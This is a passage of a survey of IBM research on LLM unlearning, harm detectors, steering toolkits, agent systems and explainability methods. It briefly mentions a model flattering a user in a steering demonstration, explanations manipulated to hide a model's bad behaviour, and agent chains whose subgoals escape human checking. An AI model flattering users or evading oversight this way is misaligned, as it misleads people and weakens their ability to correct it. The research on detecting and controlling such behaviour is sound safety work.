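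In *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that using SalUn to remove Van Gogh's style also made ink art, sketches and kitchen scenes worse. Further training on 20 kinds of object did not restore these images. In image classification, *Unmerge* (2026) reported a method that scored up to about 18 percent higher than SalUn on a combined measure of forgetting and retained accuracy, and ran five times as fast.

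### Unlearning in language models

Unlearning in a large language model (LLM) often targets dangerous knowledge. A common test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics such as biological weapons. A model that has forgotten the material should score little better than the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options.

An existing method called RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Let $M_\theta(x)$ be the activations at one layer for text $x$. RMU minimizes

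$$\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\|M_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\|M_\theta(x) - M_{\theta_o}(x)\|^2,$$

where $u$ is a random vector, $c$ sets its size and $\gamma$ is now the weight on the second term. The first term turns the activations for hazardous text into noise. The second keeps those for other text close to the original model's.

Wang, Zhang and seven co-authors, including Wei, found in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) that fine-tuning a model on unrelated tasks can undo this kind of unlearning. They removed hazardous biology knowledge from a seven-billion-parameter model, but the knowledge returned when they fine-tuned the model on school mathematics or news classification. RMU removed more of the knowledge at first than a rival method did, but the knowledge also returned faster. This matters because companies routinely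 fine-tune models after safety training.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the unlearning loss $\ell_u$:

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_u(\theta) + \lambda \left\|\nabla_{w}\, \ell(w \circ \theta; D)\big|_{w=1}\right\|^2.$$

$D$ is a fine-tuning dataset and $w$ is a dummy factor that rescales the model's output. A small gradient means that rescaling the output would barely improve the model on $D$, so later fine-tuning should be less likely to undo the unlearning. Using one unrelated dataset was enough to help against fine-tuning tasks not used in training. Across six such tasks, the penalty made RMU 23 percent more robust on average.

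Reasoning models write out a chain of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before their final answer. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), including Wei, showed that information removed from a model's answers can remain in its traces. After they applied RMU to an eight-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, its accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 61.8 to 30.7 percent. But 19.7 percent of its traces still contained relevant knowledge, correctly ruled out wrong options or pointed to the right answer, according to another language model that graded them.

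Two simple fixes barely helped. One forced the model to begin with an empty reasoning section, and the other penalized words such as "wait" that signal reconsideration. The team's own method, R2MU, applies RMU to the reasoning itself. It splits each hazardous text into segments, prompts the model to reason about each one, and pushes the activations for the resulting traces $r_i$ toward the random vector:

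$$\ell_{\text{unthink}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|M_\theta(r_i) - c\,u\|^2\right].$$

Used alone, this addition badly damages the model's general reasoning. R2MU therefore adds another term, $\ell_{\text{CoT}}$, which keeps the activations for worked mathematics problems close to the original model's. The full objective is $\ell_{\text{RMU}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{unthink}} + \beta\,\ell_{\text{CoT}}$.

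| Model and method | Traces that leak | Correct hazardous answers | Reasoning tests | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, original | 72.5% | 61.8% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| RMU | 19.7% | 30.7% | 49.5% | 46.0% |
| R2MU without the mathematics term | 1.0% | 32.4% | 0.0% | 45.6% |
| R2MU | 1.0% | 30.9% | 52.6% | 46.4% |
| 14 billion parameters, original | 86.5% | 75.7% | 65.7% | 73.4% |
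| RMU | 31.2% | 30.6% | 48.9% | 68.2% |
| R2MU without the mathematics term | 0.8% | 31.0% | 16.9% | 68.2% |
| R2MU | 0.0% | 30.7% | 63.0% | 68.4% |

R2MU nearly eliminated the leaks and kept most of the reasoning ability. General knowledge fell by five to seven points, about as much as with RMU. In a separate experiment on harmful requests, R2MU raised the average share of safe replies in the smaller model from 51.7 to 84.0 percent, compared with 63.6 percent for RMU.

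A trace that does not leak may still be useless, because the grading counts any irrelevant text as a success. *REDaCT* (2026) reports that unlearning caused reasoning to collapse on 95 to 100 percent of questions about the deleted material. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that R2MU has no theoretical guarantee and that they did not test it against attacks or further fine-tuning. That is a serious gap because R2MU builds on RMU, and the same group had shown that fine-tuning easily undoes RMU.

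### Detectors

Another approach is to check the text going into and out of a language model without changing the model. *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2024), which lists Wei among its 38 authors, describes IBM's library of tools for doing this. Each detector is a small classifier that labels text for one kind of harm, such as explicit hate, implied hate, stigma or claims that the source material does not support. Some detectors check the user's prompt, for instance for attempts to bypass the model's rules.

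Many detectors run without specialized chips because they have around 30 million parameters, compared with billions for an LLM. A search for efficient designs produced one that kept 95 percent of a standard model's accuracy and ran seven times faster on an ordinary processor. IBM used the explicit-hate detector to filter the training data for its Granite language models. Detectors can also score a model's replies during tuning, compare models before release, block harmful text during use and show whether a model's behavior drifts over time. Fine-tuning an LLM does not weaken the detector, because the two are separate.

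Achintalwar and colleagues report that much of the training text was short and written by people, and that the detectors did worse on long or evasive replies from language models. The detectors were also overconfident. When IBM deployed several of them in an internal laboratory with more than 25,000 users, people found that the implied-hate detector often flagged innocent text.

One remedy was conformal prediction, which lets a detector output both "hate" and "not hate" when the evidence fits either label. Abstaining in those cases improved the F1 score, which accounts for both missed harms and false alarms, by 3 percent on the remaining texts. Someone still has to decide how to handle the uncertain texts. The method's statistical guarantee also assumes that new texts resemble those used to calibrate it, but part of the original problem was that the style of text changed.

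Disagreement about what counts as harm is a harder limit. One sentence in the stigma detector's training data is "People from other countries do not have the same values as us." Whether it stigmatizes anyone depends on who says it, to whom and why. An annotator who sees only the sentence has to guess, and the detector then applies that guess to everyone's text. Achintalwar and colleagues recommend building detectors for specific settings with the communities they affect, recruiting annotators from different backgrounds and recording their disagreements.

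### Alignment Studio

*Alignment Studio* (Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for training a model to follow rules specific to one organization, and applies it to IBM's business conduct guidelines, which contain 306 policies. The project comes from Wei's colleagues at IBM, but Wei is not one of the paper's nineteen authors and does not appear in its acknowledgments. A component called Framers turns the policy document into training examples, about 76,000 for IBM's guidelines, most of them written by other language models. Instructors trains the model on these examples and balances rules that conflict. Auditors tests the result, partly by having people compare its answers with those of an untrained version. In one comparison, the question was what inside information about IBM's venture fund an employee could send to a brother with a start-up. The untrained version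 defined inside information, while the trained one began its answer with "None." The paper gives a few such examples but no success rates.

### Four places to steer a model

Unlearning and Alignment Studio both change a model's weights, but there are other ways to control its behavior. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *AI Steerability 360*, present an open-source toolkit that brings many of them together. Wei is one of thirteen authors. The toolkit sorts methods by where they act:

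| Control point | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The prompt | Adding sample answers |
| Structural | The weights or architecture | Fine-tuning |
| State | Internal activations while the model runs | Adding a steering vector |
| Output | How the model chooses its words | Searching for continuations that score well |

A steering vector is the average difference between a model's activations for examples that show a behavior and examples that do not. Miehling and colleagues demonstrated steering by subtracting ten times the flattery vector from the activations at one layer of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. In their prompt, a user introduced themselves as a renowned researcher with a strong view on a matter and asked whether the model agreed with a claim about it. The original model agreed with the user, while the steered model replied that it had no opinions and that no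 consensus existed. The steered reply was not flattering, but it largely failed to answer the question.

In another test, the toolkit increased a small model's attention to the instructions in its prompt. Beyond a moderate strength, the quality of the model's answers fell further, and it also followed the instructions less well. On a test of truthfulness, combining this attention method with an output control gave a better balance between true and informative answers than either one alone. Miehling and colleagues suggested a reason for this but had not confirmed it.

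Users can measure such side effects with the toolkit, but only if they think to look for them. It does not yet choose the best settings, and it runs more slowly than software built for speed. Miehling and colleagues acknowledge that people could use it to make a model comply with harmful requests, but argue that such methods are already in use and that studying them openly helps with defense. They also note that the field has not settled who should decide what a model is steered toward. IBM Research has offered a hands-on lab that pairs the toolkit with software for explaining a model's output, so users can see why a steered model gave a particular answer.

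### Systems of agents

All these methods control one model at a time. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by Wei and thirteen co-authors, argues that this focus leads people to underestimate both the abilities and the risks of AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. Its central claim is that a group of fairly simple agents, interacting with people, tools and each other, can have more agency than any of its members.

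The paper defines a system as having "functional agency" if it acts toward an objective, represents how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. A thermostat doesn't qualify because it can't adapt. According to the paper, written in early 2025, a language model meets the conditions to a limited degree, since it adapts to the conversation but mostly relies on correlations and lacks a real grasp of cause and effect.

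Miehling and colleagues describe three ways interaction might make up for such weaknesses. Agents that explore their surroundings through tools may form more general concepts, much as infants learn what "round" means by seeing and touching. Agents that predict the results of their actions and correct their errors may learn causes. Agents that share how confident they are may become better at noticing mistakes. The evidence comes mainly from psychology and neuroscience, and the paper has no experiments showing that groups of AI agents develop these abilities. The researchers say these abilities would not appear automatically, and that they are not calling for ever more autonomous systems.

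The argument about goals depends less on these analogies. Suppose a person gives a task to one agent, which assigns part of it to a second. Neither agent can set its own goals, but the pair can, because the first sets a goal for the second. With more agents, the chain of subgoals grows longer and the person's original instructions constrain each one less. People can't check every subgoal at the speed these systems work, and assigning another agent to do the checking raises the same problem.

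Miehling and colleagues draw a partial answer from the economics of contracts. A contract can never cover every situation, so it must specify who decides when something unforeseen happens. Agents could make routine or split-second decisions, while people keep those that involve value judgments or irreversible harm. The paper leaves open how to detect risk that builds up as an agent makes many small decisions that each look safe.

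## Explaining language models, 2024 to 2026

Steering a language model does not show why it gave a particular answer. Wei's early work dealt with that question by replacing the black-box model with a short list of rules. No such list can summarize a report or answer questions about it, so explanations of LLMs have to be post hoc. As the 2022 safety paper had pointed out, nobody could guarantee how closely such explanations match the model.

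### How far an explanation holds

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), with Wei as the third of four authors, studied a local version of this problem in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*. A local explanation approximates a model around a single input. For one loan applicant, it might be a weighted sum of features that comes close to the model's prediction. The team wanted to know how far the applicant's details could change before the explanation no longer matched the model closely enough.

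Let $g(x)$ be the model's output for input $x$, and $e(x)$ the output of the explanation made for one particular input $x_0$. Fidelity measures how well they agree:

$$f(x) = 1 - |g(x) - e(x)|.$$

The user sets a threshold $\theta$, such as 0.75. The method then looks for the largest $w$ such that $f(x) \ge \theta$ for every input whose features each differ from those of $x_0$ by at most $w$. These inputs form a box, called the "trust region", around $x_0$.

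The search queries the model at points inside a trial box. If the explanation meets the threshold at every point, the next box is larger, up to twice as wide. If it fails at any point, the next box's width is halfway between the widths of the failed box and the largest box that passed. The simplest strategy picks the points at random. An adaptive strategy spreads out some starting points, queries the model around each, and keeps only the half where the explanation did worst. It repeats this until it finds a failure or has one starting point left.

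A box can pass even though some untested point in it fails. For $Q$ random queries, the probability that the lowest fidelity found is within $\epsilon$ of the true minimum $f^*$ is at least

$$1 - \exp\big(-Q\,F(f^* + \epsilon)\big),$$

where $F(f^*+\epsilon)$ is the share of the box with fidelity no higher than $f^*+\epsilon$. If that share is 1 percent, 1,000 queries give a probability above 99.99 percent. If it is 0.01 percent, they guarantee only about 10 percent. Users don't know the share and have to estimate it from the same queries, so a small pocket of errors could escape both the search and the estimate.

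In an artificial test with 1,000 features, the adaptive strategy used up to 10,000 queries per box and found a $w$ of 0.0009, close to the correct 0.001. It took 5 seconds, while an adapted existing optimizer took 289. On the FICO credit data, reusing explanations within their trust regions took less than 20 percent of the queries needed to explain every case separately. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) later offered a different probabilistic guarantee that also works with any attribution method.

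Dhurandhar and colleagues tested their method on images and tables, not on language models. A box of nearby inputs is harder to define for text, where changing one word can reverse the meaning.

### MExGen

People who use LLMs to summarize a document or answer questions about it may want to know which passages led to the output. Lucas Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) present MExGen, a method for identifying these passages, in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. Monteiro Paes and Wei contributed equally to the paper.

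MExGen builds on LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution methods that change parts of an input and record how the output changes. LIME fits a linear model to the results. SHAP averages the effect of removing a part over many combinations of the other parts. Both need the model's output to be a number, but an LLM produces text. They can also require thousands of calls to the model, which takes a lot of computation for an LLM and a long document.

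MExGen first splits the document into units, such as sentences, and removes some of them. It then uses a "scalarizer" to turn the effect on the answer into a number. If the model reveals its probabilities, the scalarizer can measure how likely the original answer remains:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $x$ is the altered input and $y_1, \dots, y_\ell$ are the words or word pieces of the original answer. If the model returns only text, the scalarizer measures how similar the new answer is to the original. One option, BERTScore, uses a separate language model to compare the meanings of their words.

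The simplest way to score a unit is leave-one-out, which removes the unit and records how far $S$ falls. A second option, C-LIME, also removes small groups of units and fits

$$\min_{b,\,\xi}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big(b + \sum_{s} \xi_s z_{is} - S_i\Big)^2.$$

Here $S_i$ is the result for altered document $i$, $z_{is}$ is 1 if unit $s$ remains and 0 if not, $\pi_i$ is a weight, $b$ is a constant and $\xi_s$ is the unit's attribution score. C-LIME limits calls to about five or ten per unit and removes at most two or three units at once. A third option, L-SHAP, applies SHAP's averaging only to a unit and its neighbors.

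In this invented example, someone asks why the bank refused a loan, and the model answers, "Because debt payments took half her income."

| Sentence | Similarity of answer after removal | Leave-one-out | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Maria Lopez opened an account at the bank in 2015. | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 2. In March she asked the bank for a car loan. | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3. The bank refused because debt payments took half her income. | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
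| 4. She can apply again once she has repaid some debt. | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Leave-one-out gives sentence 4 no credit, because sentence 3 already contains the full answer. But without sentence 3, the model can still guess from sentence 4 that debt was the problem. Suppose that removing both lowers the similarity to 0.10, while the effects of any other pair simply add up. C-LIME includes the pairs in its fit, so it gives sentence 4 a small score. (The fit gives equal total weight to the full document, the four single removals and the six pairs.)

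MExGen then rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1 and splits only the highest-scoring units that pass a threshold. With a threshold of 1/3, one of the team's settings, only sentence 3 qualifies. Its ten words become separate units, and the other three sentences stay whole.

Each sentence has ten words, so leave-one-out on every word would take 40 calls. Working in two stages takes 4 calls for the sentences and 13 for the mixed units, which saves 23. If the second stage uses C-LIME with five calls per unit, the total is 69, compared with 200 for C-LIME on every word. The savings are larger for longer documents, as long as few sentences need refining.

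### Testing MExGen

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested explanations by removing the top-ranked text and measuring how much the output changed. They summarized the change as the area under a curve covering the first 20 percent of the text. A larger area means that the top-ranked passages had more influence on the output. They compared their method mainly with PartitionSHAP, a version of SHAP for text, and gave it at least as many model calls. The table shows five of the eight combinations of model and dataset. Scores are comparable only within a row.

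| Task and model | C-LIME | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short news summaries, DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| Short news summaries, Llama 3 | 22.4 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| Longer news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Questions about a paragraph, Flan-T5 | 62.7 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Questions about a paragraph, Llama 3 | 56.4 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

MExGen performed best in every combination except the longer news summaries by Flan-UL2. Leave-one-out performed nearly as well as C-LIME, so most of the advantage over PartitionSHAP does not depend on the regression. In a separate comparison on DistilBART, C-LIME did clearly better than standard LIME when both used the same units and number of calls.

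The team also compared MExGen with an LLM's explanations of its own summaries. They numbered the units of each article and asked the model to rank those that had mattered most for its summary. For Granite 3.3, an eight-billion-parameter IBM model, MExGen's area was about twice that of the model's own ranking or more when MExGen could use the model's probabilities (18.9 against 9.5 on short summaries). With text alone, the lead shrank to 15.4 against 12.4. For the much larger DeepSeek-V3, C-LIME led by 12.7 to 10.5 on short summaries but only 14.1 to 13.5 on longer ones, where leave-one-out tied with the model's own ranking. Stronger models may explain themselves better still. The test somewhat favors MExGen because it measures the effect of removing text, which is what MExGen estimates.

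The user study had 88 participants from a large technology company, all self-described machine learning practitioners who use language models. They saw news articles, DistilBART's summaries and highlighted explanations, and made seven pairwise comparisons. When asked which explanation better showed how the model had produced the summary, 57 percent chose the version based on BERTScore and 35 percent chose the version based on the model's probabilities. Participants also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, although the two had performed about equally in the automated tests.

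Participants saw no significant difference between MExGen's C-LIME and its main rival, PartitionSHAP, so the study does not confirm MExGen's advantage. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that it measured perceived rather than actual faithfulness. In *CafGa* (2025), an outside study, participants found explanations made with a tool for customizing attributions more useful than those from MExGen or PartitionSHAP.

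Monteiro Paes and colleagues also warn that a developer could manipulate post hoc explanations to hide a model's bad behavior. They suggest that a different party compute the explanations and be allowed many queries to the model. MExGen suits this arrangement because it can work from output text alone.

### ICX360

MExGen is one of three methods in an open-source IBM toolkit described in *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025). Wei and Ronny Luss co-led the project. Like AI Steerability 360, the toolkit gives users a common interface to several methods, but for explaining outputs instead of changing them.

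CELL, the second method, looks for a small change to the prompt that produces a contrasting response, such as one that contradicts the original or that a user would like less. The changed prompt is the explanation. In the loan example, replacing "half" with "little" might lead to a contradictory answer, which would suggest that the original answer depended on that word. CELL uses another language model to propose replacement words. For long prompts, it limits the search to a fixed number of model calls.

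Token Highlighter, the third method, calculates how sensitive the probability of a response is to each word or word piece in the prompt. Inside the model, a vector $v_i$ represents word piece $i$, and its score is the length of a gradient:

$$\left\|\nabla_{v_i} \log p(y \mid x)\right\|_2.$$

Averaging these scores gives a score for a phrase or sentence. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the vector, which may differ from the effect of deleting the word.

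The choice of method depends partly on how much of the model a user can access:

| Access | Methods in the toolkit |
|---|---|
| Output text only | MExGen, CELL |
| Output text and probabilities | MExGen with the probability scalarizer |
| Gradients | Token Highlighter |
| Attention scores, which link output words to input words | None as of 2025 |

ICX360's three methods are all local and post hoc in the taxonomy of IBM's earlier AI Explainability 360 toolkit. ICX360 explains outputs in terms of inputs, so it leaves out mechanistic explanations, which describe a model's internal workings. Other researchers have started to use the toolkit. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used it to run MExGen on three models with seven or eight billion parameters.

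### Tracing behavior to training data

Training data may also explain a model's answer. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) studies how to find the training examples that influenced a model's answers when only the finished model is available. A developer can retrain the model without an example to see what changes, or examine versions saved during training, but someone who downloads a published model usually can't do either.

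Wei and colleagues argue that the question then has to change. The finished model does not show how much an example contributed during training, but an analyst can measure how sensitive the model is to that example now. Their standard is further training. Starting from the finished weights $\theta^f$, the analyst trains once on all the data $D$ and once on the data without example $i$, written $D_{-i}$, and compares the results:

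$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\big[g(\theta^f + \Delta\theta(D_{-i})) - g(\theta^f + \Delta\theta(D))\big].$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights and $g$ is the quantity to explain, such as the model's error on a test case. If that error is 0.30 after further training on all the data and 0.34 without example $i$, the example's score is 0.04. The score subtracts the result for the full data because most neural networks would keep changing with more training anyway. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over random factors such as the order of the examples.

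This standard is very expensive. Testing 100 examples with 100 random orders takes 10,000 training runs, so in practice people need approximations. The simplest is a first-order method, which multiplies two gradients:

$$\hat a_i \propto \nabla g(\theta^f)^{T}\, \nabla L_i(\theta^f),$$

where $L_i$ is the model's error on example $i$. The score is high if a small change in the weights that helps with the example also helps with the test case. Influence-function methods also account for the curvature of the training error, using its matrix of second derivatives $H$:

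$$\hat a_i \propto \nabla g(\theta^f)^{T}\,(H + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla L_i(\theta^f),$$

where $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable and $I$ is the identity matrix. Wei and colleagues showed that both kinds of method approximate further training, even if the original training stopped before the model had settled.

Wei and colleagues compared eight methods with the standard on four tabular datasets, one image dataset and one text dataset. First-order methods matched it well at first but less well as further training continued. For most influence-function methods, the match declined less but was never as close as the first-order methods' best. This was surprising because earlier research had generally rated influence functions higher. Which kind is better depends on the amount of further training, and they leave open what the right amount is.

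All the methods did much worse on images and text. Wei and colleagues concede that the approximations may not resemble further training at all in those cases, which limits their use for LLMs. The approach also requires the training data, but many developers publish a model's weights without it.

### Inside the model

Wei has also worked on mechanistic explanations, which ICX360 leaves out. Researchers look for circuits, small networks of components inside a model that together produce a behavior. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that rewrites a model's activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features seem to represent a single concept.

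The usual way to find a circuit is to change activations and measure the effect on the output, which becomes very slow with so many features. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, propose a faster method called CircuitLasso. It runs the model on many texts, records the features at an earlier layer, $Z_i$, and a later one, $Z_j$, and solves

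$$\min_A \; \|Z_j - A^{T} Z_i\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{k,l} |A_{kl}|.$$

The first term measures how well the earlier features predict the later ones. The second pushes most of the entries in $A$ to zero, much as the penalty in Wei's 2019 rule models removed unneeded rules. Each remaining entry links two features.

The team checked accuracy on 17 tasks for small models whose circuits researchers already knew, using ordinary model components instead of autoencoder features. EAP and EAP-ig are existing methods that estimate the effects of changing activations.

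| Method | Average number of wrong links | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds |

CircuitLasso was about as accurate as EAP-ig and three times as fast. Most of its errors were missing links rather than false ones.

The team then applied CircuitLasso to autoencoder features in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, using sentences from a grammar test. A feature for words ending in "-self" persisted from layer 8 to layer 12. But the method also linked "hunger/thirst" to "-self", probably because the two often appeared in the same sentences. Another link ran from eating to hunger, the reverse of the usual order, because the method assumes that influence runs from earlier layers to later ones. Yin and colleagues suggest that such links can reveal biases in the data, and caution against reading the weights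 as exact causal effects. Regression alone can't show whether the model uses a link or whether two features merely occur together. Tests that removed features and links confirmed that a small subset largely determined the predictions.

In a practical test, models predicted people's professions from biographies after training on data in which gender and profession were linked. The team ranked the features at one layer by their effect on the prediction, then identified those related to gender by hand and removed them. With Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google, and a retrained final classifier, accuracy on balanced data rose from 70.8 to 96.9 percent. SHIFT, which relies on changing activations, reached 96.0 percent but took 1,056 seconds, compared with 125 for the team's method, not counting the manual work. Because the test used a single layer, it supports the choice of features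 more than the links between them.

Outside researchers have questioned whether autoencoder features represent what their labels suggest. They took features that seemed to track reasoning and inserted a few words associated with them into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the setup, 45 to 90 percent of the features activated. Yin and colleagues check labels partly by changing words in a prompt and seeing whether the feature responds. This is a sensible check for a label such as "-self", but it could not distinguish a feature that tracks reasoning from one that tracks the words that usually accompany reasoning. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their findings about GPT-2 small may not hold for models whose features are more entangled.

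Unlike CircuitLasso, causal tracing intervenes directly on a model's components. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026), Yan, Wei and colleagues look for the group of components that most affects a chosen measure, such as accuracy or fairness. Testing components one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination, but the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the size of the model. Their method therefore allows partial changes to each component during the search, so it can use gradients to improve the whole selection at once. A gradually changing penalty then pushes each component fully into or out of the group and keeps the group small.

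Yan and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 medium with WinoGender, a dataset for measuring gender bias. It ran 1.76 times as fast as ranking components individually and found a better group. A greedy search, which builds the group one component at a time, did slightly better but took 229 times as long.
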